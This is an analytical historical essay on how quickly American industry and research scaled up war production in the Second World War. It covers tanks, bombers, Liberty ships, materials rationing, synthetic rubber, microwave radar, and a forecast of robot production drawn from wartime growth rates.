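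The early change did little damage because construction had not begun. Engineers could prepare the M3 and plan the factory's layout while builders put up the plant. Workers moved in machinery before the last wall was up, and a steam locomotive heated the building for several weeks until its power plant was ready. Sources disagree about when the plant was finished: *Supporting Our Troops. Defending Our Nation* (2014), by the Army's tank and vehicle command (TACOM), gives January 1941, whereas Wanek gives April. The January date can only refer to the building, since the machinery was just arriving then.

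The date of first output also depends on what counts as output. Two M3s performed for a crowd of 2,000 on April 24, 1941, but Jackson's monthly figures begin in July. By the autumn, TIME reported, Chrysler was making seven tanks a day and aiming for fifteen. At 26 working days a month, fifteen a day is about 390 a month, a rate the plant reached in the spring of 1942. Chrysler therefore took nearly two years from Knudsen's first inquiry to reach the full rate planned in 1941. After Pearl Harbor the government asked for 1,000 a month, which the plant never achieved.

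The second change of model could have been more disruptive because the plant was already making hundreds of M3s a month. TACOM says that Chrysler switched to the M4 without losing a single tank, and Bos and Talbot agree that production continued without interruption. Jackson's figures show how abrupt the switch was, with M3 production, including the M3A4 variant, falling from 457 in June 1942 to 390 in July and 31 in August. But they leave out the M4, so they can't confirm that no production was lost. TACOM's claim is plausible because builders had started a second assembly bay in March, which may have let Chrysler prepare for the M4 while still making the M3. Its precision still deserves suspicion, since it comes from an Army command's own brochure.

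The Detroit plant and another new plant run by General Motors' Fisher Body division made about 40 percent of all American tanks during the war. The country eventually built more tank capacity than it needed. Its sixteen tank plants could have produced 7,705 tanks a month in 1943, but output peaked at about 4,000 as the Army reduced its requirements. Four of the plants closed by the end of that year.

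### Design changes and the block system

Design changes became expensive once a factory was tooled and its production line was running. Engineers had to revise blueprints, suppliers had to make new parts, and the factory might need new tools and a rearranged line. Early orders for the M2A4 light tank involved 14,000 individual pieces and 2,000 blueprints, and a flaw in one critical piece could disrupt the whole line. Carmakers were better prepared for changes than most manufacturers because they changed their models every year. The Ordnance Department largely insisted on tank improvements despite the disruption.

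Ford kept unusually detailed figures for the B-24 bomber, which it built at Willow Run in Michigan. According to Wanek, 372 modifications to the initial design took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. The retooling would occupy 1,000 workers for six weeks at 48 hours a week. Changes to the nose turret gun in 1943 took another 53,456 engineering hours and 208,271 retooling hours. Changes to this one part required more engineering than the 372 earlier modifications combined, so the number of changes is a poor guide to the delay they cause.

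Ford handled design changes with a block system. It built a fixed number of aircraft to one design, even if parts of the design were already out of date, and introduced changes together at the start of the next block. If a block contains 100 aircraft and the Army requests a change after Ford has built ten, the factory finishes the other 90 to the old design while engineers prepare the drawings, tools and layout for the new one. The line stops less often, and workers have a stable design for a known period.

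The drawback was that the Army received bombers it already knew how to improve. Larger blocks interrupted production less often but delayed urgent changes longer. The changes still required engineering and retooling, but the system allowed much of that work to be done while the line kept producing.

Chrysler accepted a similar compromise with the M3 tank. The Army judged it obsolete soon after production began, and Bos and Talbot call it "seriously flawed," but Chrysler built 3,352 tanks of the M3 series before completing the change to the M4. If Chrysler had waited for the better design, the Army would not have had those tanks during the first year of production.

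## Dividing scarce materials and setting feasible targets

After Pearl Harbor, money soon stopped limiting American war production. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion in six months, and the military and other buying agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts in the first half of 1942. *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of wartime administration, notes that these contracts exceeded the economy's total output in its best previous year. Many firms accepted orders when their plants were already full. Because the contracts competed for the same steel, copper and valves, placing more of them could make each one take longer.

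### Priority inflation

Since 1940, officials had dealt with competing orders by giving them priority ratings, which obliged suppliers to fill higher-rated orders first. The ratings initially ran from A to C, with ten grades for each letter. An official could avoid blame for a late contract by giving it the top grade, A-1, and contractors could rate their own orders to suppliers just as highly. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how so many orders received the top grade that in November 1941 officials split it into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. They later added still higher grades. A high rating became known as a "hunting license" because it let a firm look for materials but didn't guarantee that they existed.

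Suppose a mill rolls 100 tons of steel a month and ten new plants need 100 tons each. If the mill supplies them one after another, the first plant has its steel after one month and the last after ten, an average wait of 5.5 months. If all ten have the top rating and the mill divides its steel equally, none has enough until the end of month 10. By the end of month 5 the mill has shipped 500 tons either way, which is all the steel for five plants or half the steel for ten.

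If officials approve five more top-rated plants at the end of month 5, the mill has to divide its output fifteen ways, and the original ten plants wait 12.5 months for their steel instead of 10. A copper shortage would make matters worse, because a plant without wiring can't operate and the steel in its frame is hard to reuse.

Much the same happened in 1942. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Locomotive works made tanks when the country needed locomotives more. The government also built factories for which it had neither workers nor materials. In April the War Production Board began to require its approval for new plants, but it automatically approved those the armed services requested. The number of new plant projects did not fall sharply until after the middle of the year.

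### The feasibility dispute

The board's Planning Committee, led by the economist Robert Nathan, estimated how much the economy could produce with all available workers employed, and how much of that could go to the war. It then converted the military program into dollars, materials and labor, and compared it with that estimate. Simon Kuznets, an expert on measuring national income, ran the committee's program analysis. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, describes the approach as an analysis of national product and the labor force.

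In February 1942 this method gave a limit for munitions and war construction of $40 billion that year, out of a national income of $105–110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, out of about $125 billion (Civilian Production Administration, *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board*, 1946). Schedules for 1942 had already reached $47 billion, and Nelson, the board's chairman, decided to aim for that figure despite the limit.

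Kuznets produced a fuller analysis in August. This time he relied mainly on recent production rates and his judgment of how fast they could rise, because a shortage of one material did not alone prove that a program was impossible. An apparent shortage of metal might really be a shortage of finished components, caused by poor organization or too few workers. His estimates for 1943 were well below what the services wanted, although the size of the gap depends on what one counts.

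| Munitions and construction for 1943 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Feasible output, February 1942 estimate | $60 billion |
| Feasible output, September 1942 estimate | $75–80 billion |
| Military and related goals, September 1942 | About $85–90 billion |
| The same goals plus work left over from 1942 | About $97 billion |

*Full Tide of War*, a later part of the Budget Bureau's history, gives a total of $115 billion for the programs that Nathan called impossible at a board meeting on October 6. If this larger figure includes soldiers' pay and food, which the committee had put at about $10 billion for 1943, that would explain some of the difference.

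Lieutenant General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, rejected the committee's analysis in September. Nathan complained that Somervell had missed the importance of keeping the program feasible and of creating a senior body to set its goals. The economists wanted this body to include people responsible for military strategy, production and social policy. They insisted in reply to Somervell that strategy and production were inseparable, which suggests that he objected to giving civilians a say in military requirements. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the immediate question was whether industry could equip the forces for a successful invasion in 1943. Under Secretary of War Patterson and the Navy's head of procurement sided with Somervell.

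Military procurement officers also believed that the economy would adjust if they were free to buy what they needed, and generals and admirals called for further cuts in civilian goods. High goals could push industry to produce more, as Roosevelt had hoped when he asked for 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks in 1942. The economists' own estimate for 1943 had risen by at least $15 billion in seven months, so Somervell had some reason to doubt that they had found a firm limit.

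Nathan and Kuznets accepted that high goals could be a useful stimulus. They thought even an impossible total would do little harm if officials could control which items factories made first, but officials had no such control. Factories were ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on the difficult ones needed to go with them. This was the economists' strongest argument because it did not depend on the economy's exact limit.

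Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the program. On November 12 the Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $40 billion to $31 billion, though the cut mostly reflected production shortfalls that had already occurred. Cuts for 1943 could save more material. Planned aircraft production for that year, at one point 109,000, eventually fell to 86,000.

By one War Production Board measure, total war output in 1943 was $79.8 billion, at the top of the range the economists had predicted. This match is less impressive because the same measure puts 1942 output at $66 billion. *Full Tide of War* implies only about $44 billion for 1942, so the two must differ in coverage or prices.

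### The Production Requirements Plan

While this dispute continued, officials were trying to replace the failing priority system. A few manufacturers had been using the Production Requirements Plan voluntarily since December 3, 1941. On June 2, 1942, the War Production Board made it compulsory for about 30,000 plants in the metal industries, starting in the third quarter.

Each manufacturer reported to Washington its products and their ratings, its stocks of materials, and its expected monthly needs. Officials added up the requests and compared the total with the expected supply. After dividing the supply among broad programs, they reduced individual requests and told each plant what it could buy over the next three months. They could allow for existing stocks and avoid sending steel to a plant that lacked the copper to use it.

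But a company making valves often did not know whether its valves would go into a warship or a refinery. The form also did not include production schedules, so officials could not tell whether a plant was making more than anyone needed. The reports took a long time to process, and Nathan admitted that the plan had not worked fully in its first quarter.

In early September the Planning Committee recommended allocating materials through the makers of finished weapons instead, beginning by January 1, 1943. Committee member Thomas Blaisdell agreed but doubted that a new procedure would settle the struggle between the board and the armed services. "We have wanted to prevent someone else from controlling," he wrote.

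### The Controlled Materials Plan

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the War Production Board in September 1942, combined ideas from the services, car-industry engineers and British officials. The board announced the result, the Controlled Materials Plan, on November 2. It covered only steel, copper and aluminum, and worked as follows:

1. Seven government agencies, including the War Department and the Navy, told the board how much of each metal their programs needed.
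2. The board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies adjusted their programs and divided their allotments among their main contractors.
4. The contractors gave shares to their subcontractors, using an allotment number that served as a ration ticket.
5. Mills filled orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

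Companies that made common parts for many customers could get their metal directly from the board. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

An allotment, unlike a priority rating, entitled its holder to a fixed quantity of material in a fixed period. In the earlier example, officials expecting 500 tons of steel over five months would issue enough allotments for five plants and postpone the other five.

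The board still had to reject many requests. For the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, but the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. It allotted 16.7 million, exceeding the expected supply perhaps to keep pressure on the mills.

The plan began as a trial in April 1943 and became compulsory that July, eight months after it was announced and more than a year after officials recognized that priorities were not working. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files dealt mostly with staffing, which suggests that the bottleneck was a shortage of experienced people.

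### Whether the plan won the war

The journalist Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 history shaped many later accounts, credited the Controlled Materials Plan with supplying the fronts with abundant firepower. His evidence was that munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. But annual totals don't show when during the year the increase came.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. By Kuznets's estimates, total war output rose only 2.3 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 1943. In statistical tests, growth in total munitions output sped up in January 1942 and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944, but did not speed up when the plan took effect. Ammunition output began growing faster in February 1943, two months before the trial started.

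The plan might still have helped factories use metal more efficiently. In the shipyards, labor productivity rose by about 12 percent between July 1943 and its first peak, but most of the gain probably came from long production runs of the same ships. Not all agencies followed the rules at first. The office that allocated certain aluminum parts to aircraft makers kept what one account called a "double set of books," asking for more than its production plans required.

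By the time the plan was compulsory, metal was no longer especially scarce. Copper output had peaked in June 1943, and aluminum output peaked in October, as orders declined. In the third quarter, agencies passed on only about 93 percent of the carbon steel the board had allotted them. They would have had little reason to leave any unused if steel had been desperately short.

These findings are enough to reject Janeway's claim, but not to show that limiting the program was useless. A dollar total can't show whether factories made the right combination of weapons and parts. The program cuts of late 1942 may also have helped bring demand for metal into line with supply before rationing was fully in force.

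Landon-Lane and Rockoff suggest that much of the early delay was the time needed to build factories. This fits the dates well, since builders completed most of the new plants during 1942. They also compare the mobilization to a gold rush, in which high profits attracted firms and workers. Profits clearly mattered, but the comparison is loose because the government financed many of the factories and manufacturers needed its permission to buy steel.

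### Synthetic rubber

Rationing could divide the available metal, but rubber required a new industry. Before the war the United States imported most of its rubber from Asia, and Japan's advance cut off more than 90 percent of its supply. *Full Tide of War* reports that on July 1, 1942, the country had 578,000 long tons in stock and expected another 53,000 by January 1944. It puts essential needs over those eighteen months at 842,000 tons, even without tires for private cars. The remaining 211,000 tons would have to be synthetic.

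Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. The German company I.G. Farben had invented Buna-S, the main type in the American program, and Standard Oil had worked out how to produce it in quantity. Arguments over which type to make and over Standard Oil's patent rights slowed the program's start, according to *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model* (Rockoff, 2016).

| Date | Event | Months after Pearl Harbor |
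|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | Plants under construction to make 800,000 tons a year | 8 |
| September 10, 1942 | Expert committee recommends capacity of 1,100,000 tons | 9 |
| May 1943 | Standard Oil's plant for butadiene, a main ingredient, is running | 17 |
| 1944 | Synthetic rubber makes up for the loss of natural rubber | 25 or more |

Bernard Baruch, who had directed industrial mobilization in the First World War, led the expert committee. Existing schedules already called for about 400,000 tons of Buna-S in 1943, out of 516,000 tons of all synthetic types, although Rockoff credits the committee with choosing Buna-S. The committee probably contributed more by adding a safety margin and pressing for one person to direct the program. Under the previous arrangements, the board's rubber officials had spent six weeks trying to get another government agency to release technical information.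 Nelson appointed William Jeffers, a railroad president, as Rubber Director on September 15.

The butadiene plant took only eight months from the committee's report, but the country needed more than two years from the loss of imports to replace natural rubber. It could wait that long because it had a stockpile and rationed tires and gasoline. Gasoline was rationed mainly to save rubber by reducing driving. Even so, the committee had calculated that a four-month delay in the 1943 schedule would leave too little rubber for the military and essential civilian transport.

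Congress had tried to speed up the rubber program in July 1942 with a bill that gave deliveries of its materials priority over all others. Roosevelt vetoed it because he wanted the War Production Board to keep control over competing demands. Jeffers later asked for the power to allot scarce materials to rubber plants himself, and Nelson refused. The plants needed many of the same valves as escort vessels and aviation-fuel refineries, so finishing the plants sooner could have delayed the vessels and refineries.

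## How output grew once factories were running

The first item off a production line usually takes far more labor than the hundredth, because workers are new to the job, engineers are still correcting drawings and tools, and parts arrive late or don't fit. The Detroit Tank Arsenal took about nine months after its first tanks to reach the production rate planned in 1941, and other war plants took longer.

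### The learning curve

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an airplane fell as a factory built more of them. The usual formula is:

cost of unit n = cost of first unit × n^(−b)

Cost can mean money or hours of labor, and it falls faster when b is larger. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts labor per unit by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours.

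| Aircraft | Hours of labor |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 |
| 8th | 51,200 |
| 16th | 41,000 |
| 128th | 21,000 |

A workforce that spent a month on the first aircraft would build the 128th in about six days. But at a constant ten aircraft a month, each doubling of total output takes twice as long as the last. Going from 10 to 20 aircraft takes one month, while going from 640 to 1,280 takes more than five years.

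The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. While a plant gains experience, it may also be adding machinery, simplifying the design or lowering its standards, and any of these can reduce labor per unit.

### Liberty ships

Liberty ships were plain cargo ships that American yards mass-produced to replace those sunk by submarines. Before Pearl Harbor, the government planned to deliver 267 of them in 1942. Losses early that year meant 267 would not be enough, and according to Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history site, expanding the yards again was probably impractical. The yards had to build each ship faster instead.

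Building hulls faster let a yard launch more ships from each way, the sloping berth on which workers assembled a hull. One way could produce six ships a year if each took 60 days from keel-laying to launch, and nine if each took 40, compared with four under the prewar schedule.

| Ships | Days | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Patrick Henry*, the first, 1941 | 150 | Keel to launch |
| First batch | About 250 | Keel to delivery |
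| Target set in early 1942 | 105 | Keel to delivery |
| October 1942 average | 66 | Keel to delivery |
| November 1942 average | 56 | Keel to delivery |
| Typical ship, 1943 | About 50 | Keel to delivery |

The *Patrick Henry* was slow to build partly because its shipyard was still under construction, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days*. The late 1942 averages come from Maritime Commission figures in the Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942). The 1943 figure, from Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*, combines 40 days on the slipway with 10 days of fitting out. Workers also spent about 35 days making parts before they laid the keel, so the full building time was closer to 85 days.

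The most famous Liberty ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, went from keel laying to launch in under five days in November 1942. Maritime Reporter (2014) calls the build a publicity stunt. Workers had assembled much of the ship into large sections before laying the keel, and they took another three days to fit it out after the launch. The average ship delivered that month had taken 56 days.

According to *Liberty Ship Production Data* (2018), shipyards completed 2 Liberty ships in 1941, 542 in 1942 and 1,294 in 1943. The first keel was laid in the spring of 1941, so the yards took about two years to reach their peak rate. Output fell to 728 in 1944, while some yards were switching to the newer Victory ship.

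Fewer days per ship did not necessarily mean less labor per ship. A yard could also save days by putting more workers on each hull or making more of the ship elsewhere.

### Willow Run

Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber plant, west of Detroit, in April 1941. The company hoped to build a four-engine B-24 every hour. The first complete bomber left the line in September 1942, about 17 months later, and the plant had finished only a few dozen by the end of the year.

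Ford was trying to mass-produce an aircraft that was never designed for mass production. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) quotes a Ford executive who visited the original manufacturer, Consolidated Aircraft, and compared its methods to a tailor fitting a suit. Ford found drawings for only about 80 percent of the plane, and many of those were inconsistent. Consolidated's skilled workers could fill in what was missing, but Ford's new recruits could not. Ford turned some 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 simpler ones.

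The Army kept changing the design, which led Ford to adopt the block system. The plant also had trouble keeping workers because there was little housing nearby and many faced a long drive from Detroit.

Production at Ford's plant rose through 1943 and passed 400 bombers a month in 1944, close to one for every hour the plant worked. Getting from the first bomber to that rate took about as long as delivering the first bomber had. Ford built about 6,800 complete aircraft during the war.

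Bombers leaving American factories were often not ready for combat. To avoid stopping production lines, the military sent new planes to modification centers, where mechanics made the latest changes. This work took between a quarter and a half of all the labor spent on military aircraft. In one case, mechanics spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

### Aircraft output by year

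The table gives rounded totals for American military aircraft. The doubling time, in months, is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(growth factor), where the growth factor is one year's output divided by the previous year's.

| Year | Aircraft | Growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,100 | | |
| 1940 | 6,000 | 2.9 | 8 months |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 | 7 months |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 | 9 months |
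| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 | Over 6 years |

Output grew fastest before the United States entered the war, but from a very low base. According to Field's *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), the country built more than 300,000 aircraft from 1940 to the end of the war, but only about one in twelve was complete by Pearl Harbor.

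Reduced demand contributed to the slowdown in 1944. According to a War Production Board report quoted by Ilzetzki, each quarterly aircraft schedule that year was lower than the one before, partly because combat losses were smaller than expected. Factories were also making more large bombers, so output grew faster by weight than by number.

### Experience, capital and pressure

Economists long treated the shipyards that built Liberty ships as a standard example of learning by doing, in which productivity rises because people gain experience. If experience explains the gains, a government has to produce a good deal before it can get them, but if the gains come from better equipment, it could get many of them sooner by ordering the equipment earlier.

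Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, tested how much learning by doing raised output per worker, using newly available records from California Shipbuilding, a yard that built 336 Liberty ships. Output per worker rose as the yard added capital, such as cranes and workshops. Quality fell, as measured by the chance of fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. After accounting for added capital, lower quality and new production methods, learning by doing explained almost none of the growth.

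The version Thompson published in 2001 was more moderate, attributing a large part of the productivity growth to added capital, but not nearly all of it. That seems the safer conclusion. Fractures are an imperfect measure of workmanship because, according to Naval Gazing, they were caused mainly by design flaws, which poor welding made worse.

Ilzetzki studied aircraft production using monthly reports that manufacturers sent to the Army's air arm. The data cover 61 plants and 204 production lines, where a line is one aircraft model at one plant. They include the hours of labor in the last plane delivered each month and the floor space in use.

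These data show a serious flaw in ordinary learning-curve estimates. Production lines that gained more experience had already been more productive the year before. The military probably gave more orders to plants it expected to deliver, so high productivity may have caused the experience rather than the other way around.

To get around this, Ilzetzki looked for changes in demand unrelated to any particular plant. He divided aircraft into six broad types, such as bombers, fighters and trainers, and predicted demand for each production line from the output of all other lines making the same type. If the military needed more bombers for strategic reasons, orders would rise at every bomber plant, regardless of the plant's efficiency.

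He found that a 1 percent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1 percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which measures output against labor and capital combined, rose by a similar amount, so the gain in hourly output did not come only from giving each worker more floor space or machinery.

Plants that were already using their capacity heavily had a 60 percent larger increase in output per hour than other plants, and about twice the increase in total factor productivity. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity." Managers under pressure replaced handwork with production lines, sent more work to subcontractors and tried to reduce absenteeism. These changes let plants shorten working hours even as output surged. The average production worker in a typical plant worked nearly 50 hours a week in 1942 but only about 45 after 1943.

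The study can't cleanly separate the benefits of experience from those of working at a larger scale, because current and cumulative output rose so closely together. It also counts hours only until a plane left the factory. Some of the work that factories saved by standardizing their planes reappeared at the modification centers, so the gain per combat-ready aircraft was probably smaller than the measured gain.

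### Productivity in manufacturing as a whole

Field reaches a much less favorable conclusion about the war economy. In his 2025 essay, he estimates total factor productivity for all American manufacturing. He adjusts manufacturers' value added for changes in consumer prices, then compares it with labor hours, weighted 0.7, and capital, weighted 0.3. Capital includes government-owned plants.

By this measure, productivity rose 3.05 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.40 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, leaving it about 9 percent lower than before the United States entered the war. *The Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023) gives annual declines of 3.7 percent from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent from 1941 to 1945. The first figure is the better guide to the ramp-up because the second includes 1945, when the government was canceling orders and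 factories were returning to civilian work. Together, the two figures imply that productivity fell about 9 percent in that year alone.

Field blames the sudden change in what factories made, the hoarding and other bad habits of a shortage economy, and the loss of supplies to enemy action. The learning curve helps explain why the first of these mattered. Even a company that had built millions of cars started a new curve with its first tank, when the cost per unit was highest.

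The same thing could happen when a bomber plant changed models. On average, a B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24. Field uses the two bombers to show how the cost of every model can fall without productivity rising across the industry. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflected a better aircraft. If it was worth only two, a dollar spent on B-29s bought a third less value than a dollar spent on B-24s, however quickly the cost of each B-29 was falling.

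All estimates for the war years are weaker because munitions, which made up about 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944, had no ordinary market price. Nobody can say exactly how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, for example, and Field acknowledges that using consumer prices to value bombers is questionable. His comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because civilian goods dominated output in both years, but it is less useful for judging how efficiently factories worked at the height of the war.

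Field's and Ilzetzki's findings appear to conflict mostly because they measured different things. Ilzetzki compared production lines making particular aircraft, while Field compared all of manufacturing before and after it took on unfamiliar products. Established lines could improve while manufacturing as a whole became less productive.

Field argues that most wartime learning concerned particular weapons and lost its value when production stopped. But Ilzetzki found that plants with large wartime output patented more over the following decade if they had been working near capacity. That is evidence of some lasting benefit, though patents do not show that postwar factories were more productive. Thompson, who studied ships, and Ilzetzki, who studied planes, also disagree about how much of the wartime gains added capital explains, but the answer may differ between the two industries.

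A government that needs output quickly may accept lower productivity. American industrial output tripled between 1939 and 1944, by Gropman's figures, mostly because the country put far more people and equipment to work. Adding plant took time to have an effect, however. Ilzetzki found that spending on aircraft buildings led to more floor space in use about nine months later.

### Wartime growth as a forecast for robots

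Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, use wartime output to estimate how quickly robot production could grow if demand surged. American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before its wartime surge and 2.8 a year afterward, which cut its doubling time from about three years to eight months. For tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47. In the cases they consider most comparable, the annual growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

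They then imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027, when the world might be making 200,000 humanoid robots a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise output to 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

The aircraft series is a reason for caution about assuming a constant growth rate for that long. If American output had kept growing at its 1940–1941 rate, it would have reached about 600,000 aircraft in 1944 instead of 96,000. Lower military demand explains part of the difference, but growth had already slowed considerably in 1942 and 1943, when demand was still high.

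Denain and Rivière's second estimate, based on factories and parts, is lower. They consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible if suppliers rapidly expand production of the precision gears used in robot joints. Much of the first year would go to building capacity. Building a new factory takes as little as six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant might take only six to ten months.

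## From new laboratory to weapon in use: radar and the proximity fuze

Engineers already knew how to make most of the wartime products described so far. But microwave radar and the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell when it passes near its target, did not exist as usable weapons in early 1940, and scientists had to develop them before factories could start. Both first reached combat within two and a half years. Building a working laboratory radar took only a few months of that time.

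### A research agency without laboratories

On June 12, 1940, the engineer Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, brought Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a committee of scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it at once and created the National Defense Research Committee on June 27. It had eight members and no other staff. Its money came from the president's discretionary funds, so it did not have to wait for Congress.

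According to Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2022), the committee decided at its first meeting, on July 2, to pay universities and companies to do research instead of building its own laboratories. That summer it surveyed academic institutions to find out what staff and equipment they had, much as the Army had surveyed factories.

Scientists and officers in the committee's specialist sections drafted a proposal for each project, with a plan, possible contractors, and an estimate of cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests immediately. Contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. The contract stated the problem in general terms and set a date for the final report. It often ran for only about six months, with an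 informal understanding that good work would bring an extension. In its first year the committee started more than 200 contracts.

Patents took longer to settle. The committee at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. After long negotiations it let companies patent their inventions in return for a free license for military use. It kept the stricter terms for large laboratories that the government had paid to set up at universities.

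The committee's job was to show that a device was practical, after which the Army or Navy would develop and manufacture it. This left a gap between research and production. On June 28, 1941, Roosevelt put the committee under a new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed by Bush, which could also pay for development and medical research. Congress now provided the money, and annual spending rose from $6.2 million in 1940–1941 to $142.5 million two years later.

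Civilian scientists led OSRD at every level. Bush could go directly to Roosevelt but rarely did, and he still needed allies in the armed services. The Naval Research Laboratory saw his committee as a competitor, and Bush got around its opposition by winning support from other Navy offices.

### The tube from Britain

A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. An echo from an aircraft 1,000 yards away returns in about six millionths of a second. An antenna of a given size produces a beam whose width is proportional to the wavelength, according to *Radar*, an official American report from 1945 by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. Early wartime sets commonly used waves about 1.5 meters long. At 10 centimeters, the same antenna would produce a beam one-fifteenth as wide, so an antenna small enough for an aircraft could distinguish targets that were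 close together.

The difficulty was producing enough power at such short wavelengths. Army researchers had tried microwaves in the early 1930s and given up by 1936. The best American tube generated about one watt at 10 centimeters. In February 1940 physicists at the University of Birmingham invented the cavity magnetron, which generated thousands of watts. A British mission led by Henry Tizard brought one to the United States that September.

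Bush's committee was ready for it, having set up a group in July to study microwave radar. On October 12 the British suggested that the Americans develop one radar for night fighters and another for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Five days later the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to host a new laboratory, called the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. Research began on November 10, several months before the final contract. The laboratory started with about 20 scientists and eventually employed almost 4,000 people.

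### Anti-submarine radar

| Date | Event | Months from start of research |
|---|---|---|
| November 10, 1940 | Research begins at MIT | 0 |
| January 4, 1941 | First echoes, from the Boston skyline | 2 |
| March 10, 1941 | First flight of an experimental airborne set | 4 |
| May 14, 1941 | Sea-search set operating on the destroyer *Semmes* | 6 |
| June 30, 1941 | Navy signs a production contract for a version of the *Semmes* set | 8 |
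| February 1942 | Ten B-18 bombers arrive in Boston for fitting with radar | 15 |
| August 21, 1942 | A B-18 finds a submarine by radar and attacks it | 21 |
| May 1943 | Allies destroy 41 U-boats, and Germany withdraws from the North Atlantic | 30 |

The laboratory built its first airborne radar set for night fighters, but during flights in March 1941 the set also proved good at finding ships and surfaced submarines. In July the British asked the laboratory to concentrate on submarines, which were then a greater threat than bombers. According to an equipment catalog on the website ibiblio, most sets of the first 10-centimeter night-fighter model, the SCR-520, became anti-submarine sets.

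The laboratory took four months to get an experimental set into the air, and another 17 months passed before the attack of August 1942. No microwave equipment reached operational units in 1941. The United States was at peace for most of those 21 months, and Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's director, half expected it to close in 1942. He made anti-submarine radar its highest priority only after U-boats began sinking ships off the American coast. In January and February 1942, Army planes without radar flew 8,000 hours there and attacked just four submarines.

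The crews also had to learn to use the equipment. In June 1942 the Army formed the First Sea Search Attack Group to test new devices and train people to use them. It reported directly to the commander of the Army Air Forces to avoid routine procedure, according to the unit's history, published by U-boat Archive. Most of its men were inexperienced.

The history's section on combat missions, also at U-boat Archive, describes what the new sets could do. On August 21 the radar operator detected a submarine 28 miles away, and the crew first saw it at seven miles. This was an early attack with microwave radar, though not necessarily the first. In its first year, the group made 18 sightings by radar and three by eye. It also claimed two sinkings, but aircrews often overestimated their successes.

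Maintenance was a serious problem. When the group sent eight bombers to Trinidad in September, it packed enough spare parts and test equipment for three weeks. Another unit then received six radar-equipped bombers with no spares or test equipment, and a third unit sent six aircraft that were not working, though a count of deliveries would have included all twelve.

Communications were poor too. On August 22 one of the group's aircraft used a magnetic detector, another new device, to track a submerged object, but nearby patrol vessels did not answer its lamp or radio signals.

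By January 1943, factories had delivered few radars intended mainly for attack. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy reported that most of the Army's sets were still for long-range warning or searchlight control and came from the Army's own earlier research. Microwave radar helped the Allies defeat the U-boats in May 1943, along with longer-range aircraft and other new weapons.

### The SCR-584 gun-laying radar

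The SCR-584 radar supplied anti-aircraft guns with a target's position. It followed the target automatically by sweeping its beam in a narrow cone. If the target moved off center, the echo became stronger on one side of the cone, and motors turned the antenna to correct the error.

| Date | Event | Months from start of research |
|---|---|---|
| November 10, 1940 | Research begins at MIT | 0 |
| May 31, 1941 | Experimental set tracks an aircraft automatically | 7 |
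| February 1942 | Formal Army trials of a truck-mounted prototype | 15 |
| April 2, 1942 | Army orders 1,256 sets | 17 |
| July–August 1944 | Guns on the English coast destroy 1,286 V-1 flying bombs in six weeks | 44–45 |

The prototype performed so well in trials that the Army ordered it within about two months. In more than sixty tracking runs, its typical range error was about twenty yards. It worked with an electronic computer from Bell Labs that predicted where the target would be when the shell arrived, so a delay in either machine could have delayed the whole system.

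Germany did not launch its first V-1 until June 1944, so the 27 months between the order and the V-1 campaign are a poor measure of how fast the factories worked. The anti-submarine program also needed far fewer sets than the gun-laying program, because a few hand-fitted sets were enough to make a squadron of bombers useful, while the Army wanted more than a thousand gun-laying sets.

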